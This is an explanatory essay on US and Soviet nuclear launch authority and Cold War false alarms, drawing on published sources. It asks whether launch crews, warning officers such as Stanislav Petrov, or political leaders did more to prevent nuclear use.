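# Are Nuclear Launch Crews and Officers More Cautious Than Political Leaders?

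## Who can order a nuclear launch, and who can stop one?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. But during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads ready to fire, and several times one side had reason, or thought it had reason, to fire them. Some of these episodes were confrontations, and others were false alarms. Historians often disagree about how close such near-misses came to nuclear use. In several of them, the person who held back was an officer on duty rather than a head of government, which raises the question of whether the people who operate nuclear forces are more cautious than the politicians who command them.

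Some people credit operators with preventing nuclear war, because officers on the spot doubted a warning or held their fire. Others credit leaders, because they turned down generals who pressed for force. Others argue that procedures would have prevented war anyway, because later checks would have caught each mistake. Still others credit luck, and think the same alarm might have ended in war with a different officer on shift.

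Launch crews are the officers who would physically fire a nuclear weapon on receiving a valid order. Warning officers judge whether sensor data show a real attack and report to their superiors, but they do not control any weapons. Senior commanders are the generals and admirals who advise leaders or command nuclear forces. The political leader has the authority to order nuclear use and is the head of state or government, or in the Soviet case the party leader.

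Any nuclear command system has to solve what specialists call the always/never problem. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) uses the political scientist Peter Feaver's standard definition, that leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. Progress on one goal tends to weaken the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one whose superiors died before they could send the code. States can keep the means of firing close to the political centre, or they can hand authority and means down to commanders in the field. Arceneaux points out that every state has to hand the means down at some point for its weapons to be usable, so the choice is when to do so.

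### The American chain

In the United States, only the president may order nuclear use, and nobody else has to consent, a rule known as sole authority. The president can ask senior officers for advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Harry Truman adopted the rule at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do.

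The time to decide is shortest when sensors report incoming missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine offshore may take 15 minutes or less. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, so the decision and the launch must both fit within that flight time. The United States could not do this until the early 1970s, when it began to deploy satellites that detect the heat of a rising missile.

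Bruce Blair, who served in a Minuteman missile crew before becoming a scholar of nuclear command, gives a detailed timetable of the response to a Russian launch in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). Satellites detect the launch within a minute. By minute four, warning teams at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack) and Strategic Command (which runs the American nuclear forces) must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high, which gives them about three minutes to decide. If they report no confidence, the process stops and the president is never told. One team could once stop the process more or less alone, but warnings now reach the president through both commands, so a lone doubter in one of them may not be enough.

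If confidence is medium or high, an emergency conference begins between minutes four and nine. The president joins, along with up to a dozen senior advisers and commanders, though in exercises and real incidents they have sometimes failed to reach a phone in time. Around minute nine, the head of Strategic Command takes about a minute to describe the threat and the options and make a recommendation. Ground radars should detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, which gives an independent check on the satellites. The president has until about minute seventeen, which leaves roughly six minutes to decide.

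The president can prevent a launch by refusing to order it, but no adviser has a veto. Advisers on the line can argue, and Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, calls this their last chance to change the president's mind. The president may also choose to wait, since nothing obliges the United States to fire before warheads land. Blair objects that the system pushes presidents not to wait. Officers speak of "jamming" the president, which means pressing for a quick decision to retaliate, and General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described a system built to drive presidents toward launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. That pressure comes from military planners and senior commanders, not from launch crews.

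At minute seventeen the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out. The duty officer there reads out a challenge, and the president answers it from a card of codes. This exchange takes about half a minute and verifies only the president's identity. Some descriptions of the chain of command imply that the secretary of defense must pass the order on. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Blair told him this was a red herring and that the secretary was completely dispensable. By law, the chain of command runs through the secretary unless the president directs otherwise.

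The war room then needs two or three minutes to write and send the launch order, which is shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to fire, the code that unlocks the weapons and a code that proves the order is authentic. One member of a team of about two dozen would send it, according to Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use but Need More*. If the whole team refused, the president could presumably turn to Strategic Command or an airborne command aircraft, which also hold the codes. The order goes directly to the launch crews and senior commanders at the same moment. In 2017 the serving head of Strategic Command and a former head said publicly that officers could refuse an illegal order. Blair was not reassured, because the commander could try to cancel the order but the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

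When a president wants to strike first, with no attack under way, warning officers have no part in the launch sequence. Blair expected long consultation in most such cases, but the protocol does not require any. As many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. Only a strike that planners had not prepared in advance would take hours or days.

### Two votes out of five

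The order reaches the crews at about minute twenty. Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, stand in silos some distance from the underground launch centres that control them, and two officers staff each centre. They check the message against codes in a safe, take out two keys and turn them together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the switches are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. This distance enforces the two-person rule, under which no one can arm or fire a nuclear weapon alone. Blair's statement of the rule makes an exception for the president.

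A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. Each centre normally looks after ten missiles but can send a command to any of the 50. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, explains that a crew casts one "vote" by turning its keys, and that a launch requires votes from two separate crews. Two of the five crews, or four of the ten officers on duty, can therefore launch all the squadron's missiles.

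Stopping a launch by refusing to take part is much harder. One officer who will not turn a key cancels that crew's vote, but the other four crews can still supply the two votes that the missiles need. To leave the squadron with fewer than two votes, at least one officer in each of four centres has to refuse. Even then, the squadron might still be able to launch. Blair, in a letter printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), described an exception, meant for when only one centre has survived an attack, that lets a single vote launch the missiles if no other crew acts to block it. At least one of the refusers would therefore also have to send a blocking command. Wiese adds that several centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. An airborne command post can also cast a vote, so its crew would have to refuse too. All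 this would stop only one squadron, and other squadrons and the submarines could still launch.

These rules reflect the always/never problem. Requiring two votes keeps a rogue crew from starting a war, and letting other crews outvote a reluctant one keeps a crisis of conscience from preventing a launch. According to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability programme removes both officers who might fire without an order and officers who might not turn their keys when ordered. Crews practise until the sequence is automatic. In *Loose cannons* (2020), Blair recalls launching scores of missiles in exercises within one to two minutes of an order. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) allows two to seven minutes for a real launch. Crews also have little information with which to judge an order. The military holds all the codes that make an order valid, so a launch officer cannot tell whether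 it came from the president or from someone else with access to the codes.

In Blair's timetable, missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines launch their missiles from about minute 35. Bombers take eight hours or more to reach their firing points, so only their crews could receive in time an order to turn back.

### The Soviet chain

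Soviet leaders spread the decision over more people and, on the best available account, left it until later. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces the route of a warning in the early 1980s. Satellites reported to a command centre south-west of Moscow, which passed the warning to the headquarters of the early-warning army. Radars also reported to that headquarters. The warning then went to the Air Defence Forces and on to the central command post of the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. An officer at any of these levels could judge the warning false and say so, but no single officer could be sure of stopping it, because some alarms apparently went up the whole chain automatically, with the human assessments following behind. Even so, a false alarm could have reached the leadership as a real attack only if the people at every level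 had accepted it or failed to object.

If the General Staff accepted the warning, its duty officer would set up a conference call. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though he notes that no reliable information exists on exactly who had to take part. He thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. If all three had to agree, any one of them could have stopped a launch, not only the General Secretary.

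What they could agree on at this point was only a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically transmit a launch order; the preliminary command connected the links so that it could. It fired nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and only after that could the leadership order a launch. It could also decide not to. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved toward launch under attack, which means firing once an attack is confirmed, in Soviet practice by the first detonations, and before it is over. (American officers, Butler among them, often use the same phrase for a launch before anything has landed.)

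Published time estimates for this chain are rough. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites an estimate of eight to fifteen minutes for checking a warning. If Podvig is right about the detonations, the final decision would not have come before the first warheads arrived, about half an hour after an American land-based launch.

Some sources dispute that the Soviets planned to wait for impact before launching. Blair (2014) holds that they followed the United States into launch on warning, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from an earlier reference book that Podvig himself edited, treats launch on warning as one of the main Soviet options. The chapter adds little independent support, since it acknowledges that almost no information was available and draws heavily on Blair's own research. Podvig's later account relies on interviews and the work of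 Valery Yarynich, a specialist on the Soviet command system, and cites few documents. But geography supports his account. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to confirm a satellite warning early, so launching before impact would have meant trusting satellites that its own officers knew to be unreliable. Podvig grants that such a launch was technically possible, but his case that it was not the plan seems stronger.

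According to the earlier chapter, the Soviet system would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, so a leader who wanted to strike first needed the defence minister to join in ordering the central command post to generate that signal by hand.

Lower in the chain of command, Soviet missile crews had even less power to stop a launch than American ones. A back-up system, Perimeter, could send up rockets that broadcast the launch order directly to the silos for 20 to 50 minutes, and the missiles could then launch without any action by their crews. Its designers considered a mode that would trigger these rockets automatically if the leadership was dead. According to Podvig, the system never operated that way and always required a human decision.

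That person might have been an officer in a reserve command post. This arrangement comes close to predelegation, in which commanders receive permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave such permission to senior commanders, mainly in case an attack killed the leadership or cut communications. Blair says the Soviets rejected the practice. But the preliminary command authorized a reserve post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Unlike the American permission, which could stand for years, the Soviet permission came minutes before it might be needed.

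### Refusing, not escalating, not using

People at different points in these chains can hold back in different ways, and accounts of near-misses often run them together.

Only someone who has received a launch order can refuse it, which in practice means a launch crew or the officers who relay orders to it. The effect of a refusal depends on how everyone else who received the order responds. In a Minuteman squadron, one refusal would probably not prevent the launch.

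A warning officer can decline to escalate, which means judging a warning false, or not raising the readiness of forces, so that nobody has to decide whether to launch. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, declined to escalate when he reported a satellite alarm as false in September 1983. He did not refuse to launch, since nobody had ordered a launch and he had no missiles. How much such an act mattered depends on who else up the chain of command would have had to believe the false warning before a launch.

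Declining to use authority means not firing a weapon that one was permitted, or believed oneself permitted, to fire. A commander with predelegated powers could be in this position. The captain of a Soviet ship or submarine in the early Cold War could be too, because crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes when they went to sea and the weapons did not yet have code locks. A president who rejects a recommendation to use nuclear weapons is also declining to use authority. In these cases there may be no later check, so the weapon might have gone off if the person had decided the other way.

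## Who caught the false alarms?

Warning officers decline to escalate much more often than the famous near-misses suggest, because early-warning systems produce false indications all the time. After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences in the previous 18 months, in which duty officers discussed odd sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Natural events on the ground or in the atmosphere can look to a satellite like a rocket's flame, and a satellite tuned to ignore them all might also miss a missile. NORAD estimated that faulty computers and communications equipment caused another two or three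 false reports a year.

Officers assessed these indications at three levels. The first was a missile display conference among duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's war room and the war room's backup site. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only at the third level, a missile attack conference. Four alarms reached the second level in those 18 months. By October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

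### The moon and the sun

In October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. A radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return from the moon, much longer than from any missile. The equipment apparently matched these late echoes to more recent pulses, which made the moon look like an object a few thousand miles away. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). The Archive relies here on a once-secret official history, Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*.

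In the popular version, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. His staff told him that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon doubted that the Soviets would attack with their leader there. Khrushchev really was in New York that week. If the exchange happened as told, an officer's political common sense helped get the alarm rejected. But the story comes from later retellings, and the Archive's account confirms only the false report and its quick rejection.

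On 23 May 1967, the radars watching the polar approaches stopped working properly. They showed no missiles, but officers feared that the Soviet Union was jamming them, as it might before an attack. According to Gizmodo's *A Solar Flare Almost Caused Nuclear War in 1967*, observers had been watching a group of sunspots since 18 May, and bright flares had broken out on the afternoon of the 23rd. NORAD's solar forecasters warned of a major geomagnetic storm just as the Air Force was putting additional aircraft on "ready to launch" status.

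The forecasters took about ten minutes to work out that the sun had caused the interference, according to National Geographic. The aircraft stayed on the ground and nobody called the president. The evidence is weaker than for the later American alarms because it relies on what retired Air Force officers remembered decades afterwards, which the space physicist Delores Knipp and her colleagues collected in a paper. The American Geophysical Union's press release about the paper, *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, says the forecast arrived just in time to avert a possible nuclear exchange. That is a guess about what commanders would have done without the forecasters, and any attack would still have required a call to the president first.

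### A radar, a test scenario and a chip

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's war room telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written to Brzezinski later that day, describes the call. The duty officer should technically have opened a higher-level call, codenamed NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers in the war room considered it, but the duty officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Throughout, Odom could hear NORAD repeating that it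 had high confidence in the system. The object was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens and went out automatically to the other command posts. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the failure. Press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

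The most detailed contemporary account is a top-secret report from Brown to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded through Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, and they were right to start the alert procedures. But some satellite and radar data also went straight to SAC and the war room without passing through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers in both places noticed that the data did not fit a real mass attack. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none. The satellites were working normally and had not detected any launches. A threat assessment conference ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post,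 without him on board.

Sources disagree about whether American nuclear forces went on higher alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate because, although he had a motive to reassure the president, he also had the records, and he admitted to mistakes over the fighters and the command post in the same report.

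Accounts differ on how long NORAD itself believed in the attack. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. This conflicts with Brown's six minutes and with what NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart, that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained at the time that Brown's report made it impossible to figure out what had happened.

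The June 1980 alarms are the best documented. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, this took less than two minutes, and SAC did it even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy.

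Six minutes after the first false report, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the war room's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

NORAD sent a constant stream of test messages to the other posts to prove that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in a communications device had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

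Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The war room's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because the conference had begun, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference closed 32 minutes after the first false report.

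On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. A software change meant to catch the error did not catch it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Odom reported that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that NORAD said it had no confidence in the data and that the alarm never became a threat assessment conference. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. From then on, SAC's duty officer would, under most conditions, have to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

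Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He was confident that people would stop any irreversible step, but he worried that after several false alarms somebody might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised the same concern about the confusion on 3 June, asking whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came right after false data. This is the always/never problem again, because officers who learn to distrust their screens are less likely to act on a false alarm but also slower to respond to a real attack.

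### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir. Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back and told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes, but he waited for confirmation of the Soviet launch and its targets before calling Carter. Odom then called again to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

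Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the call came on 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive used in 2012. Boing Boing (2016), quoting the journalist Eric Schlosser, instead links the call to the faulty chip, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

June 1980 fits much better. The November alarm came in the morning, according to a press report, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), while the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom's line about 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", which the National Security Archive uses as a headline, puts him on the Pentagon's conference call that night. Gates's figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that inserted 2s among zeros, though his 250 does not. The call on 3 October 1979 also came at about the right hour, but it concerned a single missile, and Odom's memo describes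 the episode to Brzezinski as if he had not heard about it.

So the call probably came on 3 June 1980, if it happened as Gates tells it. The evidence for the details is poor, because Gates was repeating someone else's memory 16 years later and seems to have given the wrong cause for the alarm. Odom wrote that the White House switchboard brought him in at the threat assessment level, but on 3 June that conference began more than twelve minutes into the alarm, when the command posts already thought the data were false. Odom could plausibly still have passed on alarming numbers in the confusion, but it's hard to see how Brzezinski could have been one minute from waking the president over an attack that the officers on the line had stopped believing in.

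### Yeltsin's briefcase

Only one of these alarms may have reached a head of state, and it came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets usually launched there and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. It could have looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single warhead from such a missile, exploding high over Russia, might have blinded its radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

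The rocket flew away from Russia towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, and no other launches followed. Blair estimated that senior officers took about eight minutes to judge it harmless. The next day President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had for the first time used his "black suitcase", the portable terminal that links a Russian president to the nuclear command system. Many Western accounts have since described him as within minutes of a decision to launch.

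Specialists on Russian forces, Podvig among them, doubt that the 1995 alarm came anywhere near a launch. Yeltsin had reason to display his control of the armed forces because the war in Chechnya was going badly, and some Russians suspected at the time that he was putting on a show. An open briefcase also does not mean that a launch is close. Its terminal lets the president take part in a conference, and if Russia in 1995 still worked roughly as Podvig says the Soviet chain did, that conference could at first have approved only a preliminary command. In that case, the alarm over one unexplained rocket flying out to sea was still several steps short of a launch decision.

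Russia has not published anything comparable to Brown's memos or the Senate report, so the doubts cannot be settled. It is reasonably clear that the radars detected the rocket and that word of it went up the chain of command. Yeltsin's briefcase may well have been activated, but there is little evidence that he had to choose between launching and waiting.

### Judgement or routine

The table lists the alarms roughly by the highest level each one reached. It includes one more threat assessment conference, on 14 March 1980 (Washington time), when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands produced a missile track that could have ended in Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo, the conference closed once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

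| Alarm | What the system showed | What contradicted it | Who judged it false, and how fast | Forces readied | Highest person reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, 23 May 1967 | Polar radars failing, as if jammed | Solar flares | Solar forecasters at NORAD, about 10 minutes | Additional aircraft ready to launch, none took off | Command staff, not the president |
| Moon over Thule, October 1960 | Missile attack | In retellings, Khrushchev's presence in New York | NORAD officers, quickly (no firm figure) | None known | NORAD's deputy commander, in retellings |
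| Simulated attack, 9 November 1979 | Mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Threat assessment conference, under 6 minutes by Brown's account | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Officers on the conference, not Brown or Carter |
| Rocket debris, 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile off Oregon | No second radar confirmed it | Duty officer in the war room, within minutes | None known | Odom |
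| Soviet test, 14 March 1980 | Missile track that could reach North America | Missiles landed in Kamchatka | NORAD and war room, 5 minutes | SAC readiness changed, president's airborne command post began to roll | White House staff |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | All command posts within minutes, formally closed after 32 | Bomber crews started engines, Pacific airborne command post took off | Odom, and by Gates's account Brzezinski |
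| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | One missile rising off Norway | Its course led away from Russia | Senior Russian officers, about 8 minutes | None confirmed | Yeltsin, by his own account |

Routine cross-checking was mostly responsible for ending the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms. Officers at separate command posts checked the warnings against the satellites and radars and reached the same conclusion within minutes. A different shift would very likely have done the same. The order in which sensors should detect missiles also helped officers judge warnings. In June 1978, the computers at a radar that should see missiles only late in their flight reported a threat. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had been very unlikely from the start.

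Judgement counted for more on 3 October 1979, because the war room's duty officer went against procedure. The rules required a NUCFLASH call to Brzezinski and Brown after a high-confidence report, but the officer wanted a second radar to confirm it before waking them. The whole system is built on that principle, but the officer still had to decide that it outweighed the rule. Following the checklist would have given the president's closest advisers one uncertain radar track with four or five minutes left. That would not have started a war by itself, but the advisers would have had less information than the officers in the war room.

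Routine procedures also raised the readiness of forces. On 3 June 1980, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft although NORAD had told it that there were no missiles, and the airborne command post over the Pacific took off because the rules required it to launch when a certain type of meeting was called. Hart and Goldwater defended the SAC alert as prudent, since the crews could not attack without further orders from senior leaders, and concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. How close any of these cases came to war is still disputed. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at that moment.

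We can learn little from the alarms about how cautious political leaders are, because hardly any of them reached a leader. Carter was not on the line for any of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. On Brown's report of the November alarm, he wrote that it "should have been reported to me immediately", according to *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of documents from his presidency. Two days after the 3 June alarm, he saw a fact sheet about it, which Brzezinski (1980) then sent on with Carter's questions.

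Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also protested to Carter that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary about the November alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and was disturbed by how complacently officials treated such alerts. Both leaders were in effect asking to hear sooner, which would have given them a say while the data were most misleading.

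Yeltsin is the only head of state on the list, and he apparently waited, although he may have had little to decide. Brzezinski, an adviser with no authority to give orders, also waited for confirmation, but by Gates's account he had already decided to recommend retaliation. Both cases are too poorly documented to support a comparison between leaders and officers. Warning officers and their superiors ended the other alarms, so the episodes also do not show whether launch crews would have been cautious.

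After the June alarms, Odom, a soldier on the White House staff, pressed for changes that would give a president more time. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission so that the Joint Chiefs and SAC would not review the problems alone. He also wanted the government to be able to survive a large attack and respond when the president chose, instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed.

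On 13 January 2018, a duty employee at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. The drill message had wrongly included the words "this is not a drill", although it was also identified as an exercise. Nuclear forces did not depend on the state's alert, and the military's own sensors showed no missile. Even so, according to Unredacted's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert*, emails from the time describe confusion at military bases and senior officers frustrated with the procedures for talking to state officials. One Pacific Command official heard the news in a yoga class, when a woman shouted about a missile attack and ran out. He said most people in town carried on getting their coffee. The state agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, and afterwards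 it required two employees to send any alert.

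## Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

When news of Stanislav Petrov's death spread in 2017, headlines called him the man who saved the world. He was the officer in charge of the Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellites signalled an American missile attack, and he reported it as a false alarm. Moscow kept the incident secret until the 1990s, so most of what we know about that night comes from interviews he gave years later, which are not entirely consistent.

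### Five launches

*The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010), a history of the end of the arms race that draws on an interview with Petrov, describes the start of the shift. Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Oko ("eye") satellite system. On most days he fixed the system's software in a nearby building, but twice a month he commanded a twelve-hour shift of about a dozen specialists to keep in touch with how the system ran. According to Chatham House, he was covering this particular shift for a sick colleague.

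Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was ready, and Petrov's superiors had told the staff to work around its faults. Only seven of the first 13 test satellites had worked for more than 100 days. On a normal night, a satellite picked up 15 or 20 objects for the computer to check against the signature of a rocket flame. That night, the satellite approaching its position over the American missile fields was picking up more than 30.

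At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "launch", and a light on the wall map marked an American missile base. The system rated the detection as highly reliable. Nothing like this had happened at the station before, and the operators jumped up and looked at Petrov, who told them to sit down and check the equipment. A full check would take ten minutes. The system reported four more launches within minutes, and its alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

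Two other sources of information showed no attack, but neither could rule one out. Operators watching the satellite's optical picture saw no missile, but the images were so dim that they had to sit in darkness for two hours before a shift to see anything. Radar crews told Petrov that they had detected nothing either. But radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so the screens would also have been empty in the first few minutes of a real attack. By Hoffman's figures, Soviet radars would have detected a missile from the United States only in the last seven to ten minutes of its 35-minute flight.

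So Petrov had to rely mostly on his other reasons. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he understood that an American first strike would be massive and decided that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". He also knew how unfinished the system was. The reading looked too good to him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer accepted it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

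Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) puts his decision about five minutes after the first alarm. The BBC's article says at one point that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but its account of the phone call shows that he did report them and said they were not real. Then he had to wait. He told the BBC that he realised 23 minutes later that nothing had happened.

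Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50, both to the BBC and in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview. If he remembered correctly, he sounded much surer to headquarters than he was, reporting a malfunction when he thought missiles were as likely as not to be on their way. One can defend this on the grounds that wrongly confirming an attack might start a war, while wrongly dismissing one would deprive the leadership of some minutes of warning. Petrov sometimes gave this kind of explanation, telling Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. But in the Associated Press interview, given the same year as his conversation with Shuster, he said he'd had no time for such thoughts and had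 only been judging whether the computer was reliable. The interviews don't establish whether the stakes influenced his decision.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Forden and colleagues worked out what had probably happened. The Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, through enough air to absorb sunlight reflected from the ground. That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up. A line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have hit the sun when the alarm went off.

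There were probably high clouds over Malmstrom, above much of the air that would normally have absorbed the glare. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction. Near the equinox, though, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite can line up so that clouds reflect a concentrated beam into the satellite's infrared sensors. As the light caught one cloud after another, the computer counted new launches. Petrov told Shuster it was as though a child playing with a mirror had happened to hit the system's eye. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it fits the finding of a Soviet commission, which blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

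According to GBH and Chatham House, Petrov checked other satellites and their data matched. This part of the story is probably wrong, because a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position should not have shown up on the others. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same fields from a different angle.

### The case that he mattered

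The alarm came at a tense time. President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March, the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and three weeks earlier the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and feared an attack that would kill the leadership before it could respond. As head of the KGB in 1981, he had backed Operation RYaN, a worldwide intelligence search for signs of preparation for an American first strike. Viktor Chebrikov, who later headed the KGB, was still writing in September 1984 that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Leaders who expect an attack may be more likely to believe a warning of one.

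Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles challenges the common belief that a NATO exercise in November 1983 nearly led to war. The tensions of that year make Petrov's decision look more important, but they don't show that anyone was ready to launch.

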